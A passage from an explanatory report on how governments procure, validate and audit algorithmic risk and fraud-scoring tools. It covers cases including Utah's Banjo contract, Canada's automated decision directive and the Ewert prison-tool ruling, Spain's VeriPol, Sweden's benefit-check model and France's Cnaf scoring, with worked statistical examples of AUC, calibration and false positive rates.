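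Banjo, meanwhile, had extensive access to the state's data. It could send its own queries directly to the call centres' databases, and it held the keys to the encrypted connection. Dougall's office thought some centres had probably exposed more data than Banjo needed, possibly including sensitive personal information. The office could not examine the connection in use because Live Time no longer contained any Utah data by then. An agency negotiating for access to a supplier's product should pay equal attention to the access it gives the supplier.

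The Attorney General, Sean Reyes, replied that Banjo was still building and testing the system when the state suspended the contract, and that both sides had expected its full capabilities later. That may explain the missing functions, but not why the office relied on claims it had not verified. An agency buying an unfinished product can write the contract so that each stage depends on a test. Reyes also wrote that the review had confirmed that sensitive personal information was never shared with Banjo. Call-centre staff had told the auditors this, but the auditors' own conclusion was less reassuring.

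Reyes welcomed the auditor's questions for buyers and promised to encourage state agencies to use them. But agencies were still not required to use them, so an agency in a hurry could ignore them.

### Canada's rule for federal departments

Canada has made some of these steps compulsory for its federal departments. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to new systems since April 2020, and the government last amended it in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The directive covers systems that support decisions as well as those that fully automate them. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an example of a decision that can fall under it.

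A department must complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and then publish the final results. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards can take 15% off its risk score.

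Suppose a system scores 90 points for risk, which is 53% of the maximum, and does not qualify for the deduction. It is then Level III, or "high impact". If the supplier will not explain how the model works or where its data came from, the instructions tell the department to choose the lowest-scoring option for each answer it does not know. If this removes 10 points, the score falls to 47% and the system drops to Level II. Under the 2023 version of the Directive, a Level III system needed approval from the department's most senior official, but a Level II system did not. A department could therefore face lighter duties because its supplier withheld information. Scoring unknown answers as the highest risk would give the department a reason to seek the information and the supplier a reason to provide it.

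The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires peer review, in which qualified experts examine the system before launch and the department publishes their findings or a summary. The 2023 text exempts Level I systems and requires at least two experts for systems at the highest level. The experts can come from universities, research organisations or government bodies, but also from a company that the department hires.

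The 2023 text entitles a department that uses proprietary software to a copy of every released version. The government also keeps the right to test the system, and to bring in outsiders to audit it, when a specific audit, investigation or court case makes this necessary. *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, by the law firm Osler, explains these duties to government suppliers. A routine check may not count as a "specific audit", so a department that wants to run its own tests every few months would do well to put that in the contract too. The current guidance for the assessment still refers to a clause on access and testing, and tells departments to consider how trade secrets may limit both.

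Little is known about how well departments comply. In 2024, five years after the Directive's launch, they had published only 18 assessments, according to *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* in The Conversation. Teresa Scassa, a Canadian law professor, writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal "and some are".

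Comparing those 18 with the more than 400 systems in the federal AI register, which the government launched in November 2025, would not give a compliance rate, because many of the registered systems may not need an assessment. The register includes early experiments, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that departments use 86% of the register's 409 systems internally. Some internal tools may still need an assessment, since they can help staff decide whom to investigate.

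The register could settle the question if each entry stated whether the system needs an assessment and linked to the assessment. Scassa proposed such links. Das and colleagues list fields including the supplier, data sources and results, but none for an assessment, even though the government compiled the register partly from published assessments. The Government of Canada planned to consult the public on an improved version in 2026, according to its *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025).

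## Checking that a tool works for the people it is used on

The right to test a tool does little good if nobody uses it. Canada's federal prison service had its own research staff, yet it scored Indigenous prisoners with risk tools for years without checking that the tools worked for them. In 2018, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that this broke the law.

### How validation works

Validation starts with choosing a recorded outcome to check the scores against. For a tool meant to predict violence, this might be a new conviction for a violent offence. Every record is incomplete; convictions, for example, miss crimes that nobody reports. Records can also be biased. If officials watch one group more closely, they will record more incidents for that group, and a score that exaggerates its risk will look correct.

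The agency then scores people and follows them for a fixed period, say two years. These should be people whose data was not used to build the tool, because a formula can fit old cases very well and do poorly on new ones. The period should be the same for everyone, since a person has more chances to reoffend in five years than in one.

Once the outcomes are known, the agency can test how well the tool ranks people. It pairs each person who had the outcome with each person who did not, then calculates the share of pairs in which the first person has the higher score, counting ties as half. Statisticians call this share the area under the curve, or AUC. Chance alone would give 0.5, and a perfect tool would give 1.

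A tool can rank people well and still be wrong about how risky they are. If it doubled everyone's risk estimate, the order would stay the same and so would the AUC. A calibration check can catch this error by testing whether about 20% of the people given a 20% risk have the outcome.

Finally, the agency repeats both tests for each group, because a small group's results can have little effect on the overall result. In this invented example, a tool gives each of 10,000 people a risk of either 20% or 50%, and 500 of these people belong to a minority.

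| Invented example | People | Had the outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, scored 20% | 6,700 | 1,340 | 20% |
| Everyone, scored 50% | 3,300 | 1,560 | 47% |
| Majority, scored 20% | 6,500 | 1,300 | 20% |
| Majority, scored 50% | 3,000 | 1,500 | 50% |
| Minority, scored 20% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Minority, scored 50% | 300 | 60 | 20% |

The overall AUC is 0.65, and an agency that looked only at the first two rows would be fairly satisfied. For the 500 people in the minority, however, the AUC is exactly 0.5, so the score predicts no better than chance. Yet 60% of them get a high score, compared with 32% of the majority. An agency can also compare false positive rates between groups, which matters a great deal in benefit checks.

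### Eighteen years of complaints

Jeffrey Ewert, who is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. He challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used on prisoners. The Supreme Court of Canada described them in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). The Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised measures psychopathy, though the service also used it to assess the risk of reoffending. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide assess the risk of violent reoffending. The Static-99 estimates the probability of sexual and violent reoffending, and the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender rates the risk of sexual reoffending for use in treatment. Officials considered results from some of these tools, among other factors, when they set Ewert's security classification, refused him escorted absences and decided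 whether to recommend parole.

Ewert first complained in April 2000. The service acknowledged that questions about the tools remained open and that it knew of no research validating them for Indigenous prisoners. It said it would get an opinion from an independent body, but never did. In June 2005 it closed his complaint, explaining that it was reviewing its tools. Federal courts dismissed his first challenge in 2007 and 2008, partly because that review was still under way. When the rest of his claim came to trial in 2015, the judge saw no evidence that the service had ever finished the research.

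The trial judge relied mainly on Stephen Hart, a psychologist who testified for Ewert. Hart said that the tools, which researchers had developed and tested on mostly non-Indigenous people, probably worked differently for Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the bias was small and tolerable or profound and intolerable. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, considered the tools valid and free of cultural bias, but the judge gave her evidence little weight. An appeal court then overturned the ruling because Ewert had not shown that the tools were likely to produce false results.

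### What the Supreme Court decided

Canada's prison law requires the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that information it uses about prisoners is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". The government argued that this was a rule about record-keeping. On that reading, the service would have to copy a score correctly into the file but would not have to check whether the score meant anything. The government also argued that an actuarial score cannot be accurate or inaccurate, only a stronger or weaker predictor.

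Seven of the nine judges disagreed. Justice Wagner wrote for them that a duty covering "any information" includes test scores, and that the service can meet it by relying on scores that predict strongly rather than poorly. Ewert had to show that the service had failed to take reasonable steps, not that the tools were wrong, and the majority agreed that it had failed. The service had known of the concerns since 2000, and research would have been difficult but feasible. It had studied some of its other tools and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners.

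The majority also pointed out that an untested tool can instead underestimate the risk some prisoners pose, which makes the public less safe. If the service wanted to keep using the five tools, it had to research, at a minimum, whether and how far they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might have to stop using them on these prisoners or change how it used them.

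Ewert's claims under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of Canada's constitution, failed. To establish his claim that the tools arbitrarily deprived him of liberty and security, he had to show that using them on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the aim of predicting reoffending. Hart's uncertainty about the size of the bias was not enough to show this. The equality claim failed because the evidence showed only a risk that the tools were less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, not that they overestimated these prisoners' danger. The majority also declined to recognise a new constitutional principle that the state must obey the law, because Ewert had not argued the point in detail.

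The missing research therefore counted against the service under the prison law and against Ewert under the Charter. That is awkward, since a prisoner cannot follow thousands of other prisoners for years and the service was much better placed to do the research.

Ewert's victory was also narrow in practice. The majority declared that the service had broken the law, but the declaration did not invalidate any decision about him or restore the trial judge's order against using the tools' results in his case. He would have had to start new proceedings to seek either outcome.

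Justice Rowe, joined by Justice Côté, agreed about the Charter and shared the concern about the service's inaction, but read the accuracy duty as the government did. He thought Ewert should have challenged particular decisions through judicial review. He also asked how valid a tool must be to count as "accurate", and whether the service would have to test a tool separately for Métis people and other Indigenous people, or for people living on and off reserves. The question about groups has no neat answer, because each division makes the samples smaller and at some point the results mean little. That limit doesn't justify skipping large groups such as Indigenous people, who made up more than a quarter of federal prisoners by 2020/21.

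### The scale that decides where prisoners start

Four years after the ruling, the Auditor General of Canada's *Systemic Barriers* (2022) examined a tool that Ewert had not challenged. The Custody Rating Scale helps staff choose a security level for every person entering federal prison. It has 12 items (Leitch, *The Constitutionality of Classification*). The items form two subscales, one for adjustment to prison and one for security risk, which together produce a rating of minimum, medium or maximum (McKendy, Woodard and Keown, *Revalidation of the custody rating scale for Indigenous men offenders*). The starting level matters because people who begin in minimum security are more likely to get parole when they first become eligible.

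The auditors looked at initial placements from April 2018 to December 2021.

| Group | People admitted | Placed in minimum security | Placed in maximum security |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 6,831 | 36% | 6% |
| Indigenous men | 3,880 | 19% | 11% |
| Black men | 1,134 | 23% | 15% |
| White women | 549 | 49% | 2% |
| Indigenous women | 462 | 26% | 8% |
| Black women | 50 | 74% | 0% |

These gaps could exist even if the scale were accurate, because groups can differ in their criminal records and in their behaviour in prison. The scale also gives a lot of weight to age, which is a strong indicator of misconduct in prison, and Indigenous and Black prisoners are on average younger when they arrive. Validation could test whether the scale exaggerates their risk, but the service had not validated it since 2012. It had developed the scale more than 30 years earlier on a sample of men and had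 never validated it for Black prisoners.

Earlier tests of the scale had been favourable. Barnum and Gobeil (2012), in *Revalidation of the custody rating scale for aboriginal and non-aboriginal women offenders*, found no evidence that it put Indigenous women in too high a security class. By the time of the audit, that result was ten years old, and the share of Indigenous people among federal prisoners had risen from 20% to 27%.

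Staff overrode the scale's rating in 30% of assessments, almost half the time to a higher level. They raised 53% of the minimum ratings given to Indigenous women, compared with 27% for other women. For men, they raised 46% of Indigenous prisoners' minimum ratings and 33% of other prisoners'. Staff were also about half as likely to lower a medium rating when the prisoner was Indigenous (10% against 19%). Their overrides therefore widened the gap for Indigenous prisoners. Most overrides for Black prisoners lowered the rating, so the high share of Black men in maximum security came from the scale.

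The Auditor General of Canada also read 20 files in which staff had moved an Indigenous prisoner to a higher level than the scale recommended. The service's policy required staff to consider whether culturally appropriate options, such as a healing lodge, could reduce the risk. None of the 20 files showed that they had. Because the auditors selected only files with upward overrides, the finding is weak evidence about other cases, but the service was not monitoring whether staff considered these options.

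### What the tests found

The service agreed to validate the scale for Black men and revalidate it for women and Indigenous prisoners, with results by December 2023, and it did so. The researchers used admissions from 2013/14 to 2018/19 and checked whether each person had at least one recorded security or behavioural incident during the sentence. The results below are for men starting a new sentence and come from three 2023 Correctional Service of Canada reports: *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Men Offenders*, *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* and *Validation of the Custody Rating Scale for Black Men Offenders*.

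| | All men | Indigenous men | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of men | 23,007 | 5,967 | 1,813 |
| Had an incident: rated minimum | 35% | 39% | 41% |
| Had an incident: rated medium | 64% | 68% | 68% |
| Had an incident: rated maximum | 91% | 93% | 92% |
| AUC | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.697 |

The scale ranks the three groups about equally well. It gives no percentages, so checking its calibration means comparing the incident rates of people with the same rating in each group. Those rates are roughly the same, and where they differ, Indigenous and Black men had slightly more incidents than their rating would suggest. On this evidence, the scale does not exaggerate their risk. The service also reported in its *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Women Offenders* (2023) that the scale predicts outcomes for Indigenous women.

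That result is more favourable to the scale than many critics would have expected, but the choice of outcome weakens it. Prison staff decide what to record as an incident, so if they watch Indigenous and Black men more closely, the test would hide any exaggeration in those men's scores. Conditions also differ between maximum and minimum security, which may affect how prisoners behave and how much of their behaviour staff record. The researchers counted incidents over the whole sentence rather than a fixed period, so men with long sentences had more time to have one. An incident of any kind is also an imprecise measure of the risk of escape or danger to the public, which the service must consider by law.

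The scale did much worse for men who returned to prison after their conditional release was revoked. Their AUC was 0.58 in all three studies, not far above chance. Among Indigenous men rated maximum, 61% of those returning had an incident, compared with 93% of those starting a new sentence. Returns made up about 25% of Indigenous men's admissions in the data and about 20% of other men's, so the weakness affects Indigenous men somewhat more. The published summaries report this weakness, but their headlines mention only that the scale works "at intake".

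The service's use of the scale has changed less. The Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) describes a guidance tool, still in development, to help staff consider Indigenous prisoners' social history and strengths. In April 2026, the scale was still an annex to the service's rules on security classification, *Commissioner's Directive 705-7* (2018). After the audit, Ivan Zinger, then the ombudsman for federal prisoners, told a parliamentary committee that the service was "very good at producing a lot of corporate documents" but that the work did not reach the penitentiary floor, meadowlakeNOW reported.

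The overview lists no study devoted to Ewert's five tools, but it refers to outside research, including *Too risky to use, or too risky not to* (2024), which reviews 91 studies of 22 risk tools comparing Indigenous people with white majorities. Before the ruling, Gutierrez, Helmus and Hanson had concluded in *What We Know and Don’t Know About Risk Assessment*, a review for Canada's public safety department, that commonly used scales do predict reoffending among Indigenous people. This finding doesn't settle whether the scales predict as well for them as for other people, or whether a given score means the same risk in both groups.

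Aileen Michel wants to bring a class action over the Custody Rating Scale on behalf of Indigenous women whom, she argues, the service has classed as too risky. In 2023 a court refused to let the case proceed as a class action because, according to Canadian Lawyer, the pleadings were insufficient and the claims lacked common issues. In March 2025 the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the refusal but let Michel rewrite the claim as one of systemic discrimination and apply again, according to Law360's *Federal Court of Appeal decision keeps class action alive*.

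### What VeriPol's 90% measured

Canada's prison service at least published figures that outsiders can analyze, whereas Spain's National Police gave a single number for VeriPol, software that reads reports of violent robbery and estimates which are false. In 2018 the police presented it as more than 90% accurate. *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol*, by the investigative newsroom Civio, traces the tool to a study by university researchers and a police officer, who had 1,122 robbery reports from 2015, 534 of them true and 588 false. The accuracy figure measures how well VeriPol sorted these reports, more than half of which were false.

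Police stations receive a smaller share of false reports than the researchers' collection contained. In 2019 officers ran 49,702 robbery reports through VeriPol and concluded, with its help and by other means, that 2,338 were false, or just under 5%. If the tool were right about 90% of false reports and 90% of true ones, about 91% of the reports it flagged in the researchers' collection would be false. With the 2019 mix, it would flag some 2,100 false reports and 4,700 true ones, so more than two-thirds of the reports it flagged would be true.

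The police surely missed some false reports, so 5% is probably too low. Researchers at the University of Valencia criticised the tool for assuming that 57% of such reports are false, a figure linked to the large number of unsolved robberies. If that were right, about 92% of flagged reports would be false. The tool's precision could therefore be between 31% and 92%, depending on the true share of false reports, which nobody had established.

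In a June 2017 trial in Málaga and Murcia, the person eventually confessed to lying in about 84% of the cases VeriPol flagged. But if officers pressed people harder after a flag, the flags helped produce the confessions that were used to confirm them. The 84% figure also doesn't measure how many false reports VeriPol missed.

The Valencia researchers noted that officers write the reports, so VeriPol analysed the officer's wording rather than the complainant's. Words such as "lawyer" and "insurance" raised the estimated probability of a lie, and mention of a number plate lowered it. An officer who always asks about insurance could make honest people look suspicious. The tool also did not account for language differences across Spain, so a test by region would have been an obvious step.

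The police stopped using VeriPol in October 2024, a few weeks after the Valencia report. The Ministry of the Interior said this was because the tool lacked validity in court proceedings. The ministry never gave Civio the technical documentation, even after Spain's transparency council ordered it to, and sent links to press releases instead.

### Compared with what?

In *Ewert* the government argued that actuarial tests are objective and so reduce the bias in clinical judgement. Wagner replied that if the service values a tool for being scientific, it should check the tool scientifically. The government's concern about bias was still reasonable, because staff raised Indigenous women's minimum-security ratings about twice as often as other women's, and abolishing the Custody Rating Scale would leave the decision to the same staff. An imperfect tool may be worth keeping if prisoners and the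 public are better off with it than without it.

The service's figures don't show how well staff would do without the scale. For Indigenous men, the security level that staff finally chose had an AUC of 0.682, slightly below the scale's 0.700. The service takes the similar results as a sign that professional judgement works. But staff see the scale's rating before they decide, and their decision matched it for 74% of newly admitted men, according to the Correctional Service of Canada's *Concordance Between the Custody Rating Scale (CRS) and Offender Security Level* (2023). Two sets of ratings that agree so often could hardly have very different AUCs. The figures do suggest that staff did not improve the ranking when they overrode the scale.

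To find out, the service could have staff assess a sample of new prisoners without seeing the scale's ratings of the same people. Staff and scale would have to assign the same number to maximum security, because either could catch more dangerous prisoners just by assigning more people there. The service would then compare later incidents, separately for each group large enough to test. New York's child-protection agency made a broadly similar comparison between its model and experienced caseworkers.

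This would still not account for the effect of the prison itself on behaviour. A stronger test would show staff the rating at some randomly chosen intake centres, withhold it at others, and compare placements, incidents and parole outcomes. It would also measure the score combined with an official's judgement, which is how the service uses it. If the scale helped most prisoners but harmed one group, the service could restrict its use for that group, as it has with other tools.

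## Measuring who is wrongly selected for benefit checks

A benefit check can delay a payment or bring an investigator to someone's home, even when the person made no mistake. Agencies tend to judge a fraud model by how many mistakes its flags uncover. A model can do well by that measure even if most of the needless checks fall on one group, so an agency also has to calculate error rates for each group.

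### When two reasonable measures disagree

In an invented example, a tool scores two groups of 10,000 claimants. In each group, it flags half of the wrong claims, and half of its flags are correct.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with something wrong | 1,000 | 500 |
| Flagged, something wrong | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged, nothing wrong | 500 | 250 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
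| All claims with nothing wrong | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| False positive rate | 5.6% | 2.6% |

Flags are equally reliable in both groups, with half of them wrong in each. Group A has twice as many correct flags as the other group, so it also has twice as many wrong ones. Because group A has slightly fewer people with nothing wrong in their claims, those people are more than twice as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in the other group.

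The general relationship is:

false positive rate = detection rate × p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision

Here p is the share of claims with something wrong, and the detection rate is the share of those claims that the tool flags. If two groups have the same detection rate and the same precision, their false positive rates can match only if they also have the same p or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

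The agency could raise the cut-off for group A, which would spare some people a needless check but miss more of the wrong claims in that group. It could also make the false positive rates equal by flagging another 278 people in group B whose claims are correct, but this would not help anyone in group A. Equal rates are therefore a poor goal on their own.

Precision is the natural measure for planning staff time. When a check can do harm, the false positive rate deserves at least as much weight, because it measures how often people with correct claims are selected. If both groups make mistakes equally often, the two measures no longer conflict, and an agency can't blame a gap in false positive rates on one group making more mistakes. The agency therefore has to find out how often each group's claims are wrong.

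### What random checks add

The false positive rate depends on unflagged claims as well as flagged ones, so the agency needs a random sample of each. Suppose staff check 1,000 of group B's 9,500 unflagged claims and find something wrong in 26. This suggests that about 9,250 of the unflagged claims have nothing wrong. Adding the 250 claims that the tool flagged wrongly brings the total with nothing wrong to about 9,500, so the false positive rate is about 250 out of 9,500, or 2.6%.

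Agencies can also measure wrongful selection by checking a random sample of all claims. Either way, the officials checking the claims should not know which ones were chosen at random. The sample should include extra claims from small groups, because a sample of 1,000 may include only a handful of incorrect claims from a minority group.

Random checks also put people under scrutiny whom nobody had any reason to suspect, which is a good reason to keep the checks light and to pay people in the meantime. France's health insurer, Cnam, nevertheless keeps some of its checks on subsidised top-up health cover random, so that it can tell whether its scoring tool still works and change the variables if necessary, according to *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), a report by the Défenseur des droits, France's national ombudsman.

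### What 1,047 random checks revealed in Sweden

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, pays temporary parental benefit to parents who stay home from work with a sick child. It introduced its machine-learning system for scoring applicants in 2013, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. In 2018 the agency's supervisor, the social insurance inspectorate (ISF), examined the results of the previous year's checks. It compared each group's share of the mistakes found in a random sample with that group's share of the mistakes found using the model. ISF concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment".

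The agency rejected this, doubting that ISF's tests were "accepted ways of testing equal treatment". The objection had some basis, because researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness and some are incompatible with each other. But if the agency rejects these tests, it should be able to point to better ones.

In 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of how Sweden's Social Insurance Agency selected people for benefit checks. The agency had refused to give the journalists the data, but the Swedish Social Insurance Inspectorate (ISF) released it. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* describes the analysis. The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency had checked in 2017. It had picked 1,047 of them at random, and its scoring model had picked the other 5,082.

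| Compared groups | Selected by the model | Wrongly flagged despite having made no mistake | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women relative to men | More than 1.5 times as often | More than 1.7 times as often | 0.93 times as high |
| Foreign relative to Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree relative to degree | 3.3 | More than 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below relative to above the median | 3.0 | More than 3 | 1.09 |

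A person has a foreign background in these figures if they, or both their parents, were born abroad.

Without the random sample, ISF and the journalists could have calculated only the last column. That column seems favorable to people with a foreign background, because flags on them were correct 1.2 times as often as flags on others. An agency with only that figure might conclude that it should check more of them. The other columns show that the agency was already selecting them far more often, and that those who had made no mistake were 2.4 times as likely to be checked as others who had made none.

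Multiplying the selection ratio by the precision ratio shows that the model found about three times as many mistakes per applicant among people with a foreign background as among people with a Swedish background. That would be proportionate if the first group had made three times as many mistakes per applicant. But Lighthouse found that this group accounted for a larger share of the mistakes found by the model than of the mistakes in the random sample. The model was therefore more likely to miss a mistake if the applicant had a Swedish background.

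The result for women is the hardest to defend, because the random sample gave no sign that they made more mistakes than men. The sample contained about 590 women and 460 men, so if a fifth of them had made a mistake, the margin of error on the difference between the sexes would be about five percentage points either way. A small real difference could also grow at the top of a ranking. If scores follow a bell curve, raising one group's average by a fifth of a standard deviation makes its members about 1.7 times as likely to score above a cut-off that 0.6% of the other group exceeds. This might explain why the model selected so many women, but it would not explain why its flags were also slightly less reliable for them.

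The ratios compare small yearly risks. Nearly 978,000 people applied for the benefit in 2017, so if a fifth of them had made a mistake, the model wrongly flagged fewer than one in 150 of the rest. Lighthouse had to assume that the model scored all the applicants. It could not study combinations of characteristics, such as women with a foreign background, because the data came in a separate version for each characteristic. The agency refused to disclose the model's inputs, so nobody outside the agency could tell what had caused the gaps.

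It is also difficult to define a correct flag, because the data recorded whether investigators found a mistake but not whether the applicant had made it on purpose. For its public estimates of fraud, the agency assumed that mistakes were intentional if an application had two or more wrongly paid days. By that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent, but a threshold of four days would have lowered the share to just over 6%. The agency would not explain why it chose two days, saying that an explanation could help fraudsters.

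The agency investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud involving this benefit in 2022 and referred 1,686 of them to the police. In 2023, prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. If only intentional fraud counted as a correct flag, the model's precision would be lower than in the journalists' analysis, and the gaps between groups could also change.

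### A fairness test that is hard to fail

After ISF's report, the agency designed its own procedure for checking equal treatment. It first compares each group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. The model fails this step for a group if the group's share doubles, halves or changes by more than 30 percentage points between the two. Only if the model fails does the agency compare the group's share of the people selected with its share of the correct flags. If those shares differ by more than ten percentage points, the model fails again, but the agency's legal department can still allow it.

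Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through both steps. People with higher education failed the first because their share had halved, but every group passed the second. The agency's own procedure would therefore have allowed it to use the model unchanged.

The limits in the first step are very wide. Women made up 56% of the random sample, and their share of the people selected could rise to 78% before the model failed because the men's share had halved. At that point, a woman would be almost 2.8 times as likely as a man to be selected.

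The second step has a worse flaw for small groups. Suppose a minority makes up 8% of the people selected and every flag on its members is wrong. Its share of the correct flags is then zero, only eight points below its share of the people selected, so the model passes. Neither step measures false positive rates, although the agency has the random sample needed to calculate them.

The agency confirmed that it uses the procedure but would not give the results or say how often it had done so. Anders Viseth, who oversees the fraud algorithm, said of being more open, "I don't think we need to be", according to Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*.

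### An investigation without a ruling

In 2020, the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal. The data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. The agency withdrew the risk profile a little over a month before it replied to IMY in September, and IMY closed the case in November without deciding whether the system was legal.

An IMY lawyer, Måns Lysén, said that any risks had ended along with the system. That is true for future applicants, but people the model had wrongly selected before then still did not know whether the agency had been allowed to score them.

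The agency told Computer Weekly that it stopped using the profile so that it could assess whether the profile complied with the EU's new AI Act. It also said that it now receives data that includes employers' absence records, and expects this to be fairly accurate. Checking a claim against an employer's record is a more direct test than judging it by how closely the claimant resembles people who made mistakes in the past. Error rates could still be unequal if some groups more often work for employers who keep poor records, so the agency would need random checks for this method too.

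ISF returned to the subject in 2026 with a report on automation and AI in social insurance. It found that the authorities could automate more steps, but that complicated rules, a shortage of reliable digital information and old IT systems limit how much they can automate, so politicians may expect too much. According to Försäkringskassan's *Svar på ISF-rapport* (2026), the report made no recommendations to the agency, and the agency had no comments on it.

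### Britain's gaps and their size

DWP can use its random control group to estimate false positive rates for its Universal Credit advances model. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain DWP's February 2024 assessment of the model's fairness. Computer Weekly reports that DWP found a "statistically significant" disparity, both in whom the model referred and in the outcomes, for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality.

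A statistically significant gap is one that chance alone would rarely produce, but it can still be small. If a model referred 2.0% of one group and 2.1% of another, with 700,000 people in each, the difference would be highly significant even though it amounted to one extra referral per thousand people. To judge how serious the disparities are, a reader would need the rates and the number of people in each group.

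A significant gap in referrals between groups could also reflect a real difference in how often their requests are fraudulent. A gap in outcomes is harder to explain that way, because it suggests that referrals are more reliable for some groups than for others.

The 2025 assessment by the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could test only age, so it recorded fewer disparities, but this does not show that the others had disappeared. DWP could separately ask a random sample of claimants about the other characteristics and explain that their answers will not affect their claims. Some would still refuse, and those with the most reason to distrust the department might be the most likely to refuse.

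### How a French household gets its score

France's family benefits fund, Cnaf, uses scoring on a larger scale than either. Every month it calculates more than 13 million scores from the data of more than 32 million people, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital rights organisation that is challenging the system in court. Cnaf began scoring in 2011. Its model is meant to find households at risk of large and lasting overpayments, which Cnaf defines as at least €600 over six months.

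The model gives each characteristic of a household a coefficient, adds the coefficients up and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. In *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, a written question to the government, the member of parliament Couturier says the coefficients of an earlier version were between −0.81 and +0.89. The household below and its coefficients are invented.

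| Invented household | Added to the sum |
|---|---|
| Starting value for every household | −2.5 |
| Receives the minimum income benefit | +0.6 |
| Income changed in recent months | +0.8 |
| Has lived at the same address for ten years | −0.3 |
| Sum | −1.4 |

A model of this kind usually converts the sum to a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^−sum), where e is about 2.718. A sum of −1.4 gives a score of 0.20. If the model is well calibrated, one in five households with this score has an overpayment of the kind Cnaf is looking for. An otherwise identical household that does not receive the minimum income benefit has a sum of −2.0 and a score of 0.12.

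Statisticians often express a coefficient as an odds ratio, which is e raised to the power of the coefficient. The odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. Here the coefficient for the minimum income benefit is 0.6, so receiving the benefit multiplies the household's odds by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A characteristic raises the score if its odds ratio is above 1 and lowers it if the ratio is below 1.

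The version in use since January 2026 takes a weighted average of scores from two models. France now collects many people's monthly income automatically from employers and other bodies, so one model covers the months before Cnaf used this data and the other covers the months since.

### Who gets the high scores

In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, to annul Cnaf's refusal to stop using the scores. Ten more organisations have since joined them. Amnesty International (2024) published their application in English.

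Their best evidence comes from Cnaf's own statisticians, who compared the 5% of households with the highest scores to all recipients in 2024. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief to the court, lists the groups that were overrepresented in that top 5%. They include people who receive the minimum income benefit, housing benefit, the allowance for lone parents or the allowance for disabled children. The pattern was the same in the old model and the new one.

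Cnaf told the court that its study was not reliable or significant. La Quadrature replied that the study covered every recipient, so sampling error could not explain the result. This is a strong answer for the scores, but it is less certain that the result also holds for the checks. Checks based on the scores reached about 1.9% of households in 2021, far less than 5%. La Quadrature thinks the overrepresentation is very unlikely to disappear among the households actually checked. It is probably right, although the Défenseur des droits found that managers of home visits use their own criteria to choose among the high-scoring cases. Cnaf could settle the question by counting the people it checked.

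Such a count exists for single parents, who made up 36% of checks but 16% of recipients, according to Couturier. A single parent was so about three times as likely as another recipient to face a check. Neither this figure nor the study of the top 5% shows how many of the people selected had been paid correctly. Cnaf could estimate that number because it built its model from national surveys of a representative set of cases. The surveys could serve the same purpose in France as the 1,047 random checks did in Sweden.

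### Whether accuracy is a defence

The applicants argue that the scoring is unlawful even if it is accurate. They read French and EU law as defining direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and they argue that scoring does this when it gives such a characteristic an odds ratio above 1. Cnaf answered that it needs these details about a household to calculate benefits. La Quadrature du Net accepts that use but says it does not justify using the details to decide whom to check.

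The claimants also allege indirect discrimination, in which a rule disadvantages a protected group without mentioning it. Cnaf partly agrees on the facts. It told the court that its targeting "by construction" tends to affect poorer households more than better-off ones, though it affects those with no income less. It added that random selection, or selection by the size of the benefit, would affect certain groups differently. That is true, since random selection would give every household the same chance of a check, but it doesn't show that the present distribution is justified.

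Cnaf's reason for looking for overpayments is more persuasive. Cnaf (2025) told its ethics committee that recipients and local offices eventually correct about 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments. An agency that wants to correct the errors nobody else will catch therefore has good reason to start with overpayments. The sums are also large. An official estimate from 2024 put fraud against the family benefits system at €3.87 billion.

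The fund's director, Nicolas Grivel, told the committee that benefits depend on what people declare, which leaves room for mistakes and fraud, and that fraud weakens the system for those who need it. He also said that recipients are the victims of some frauds, such as identity theft, according to minutes published by Cnaf (2025).

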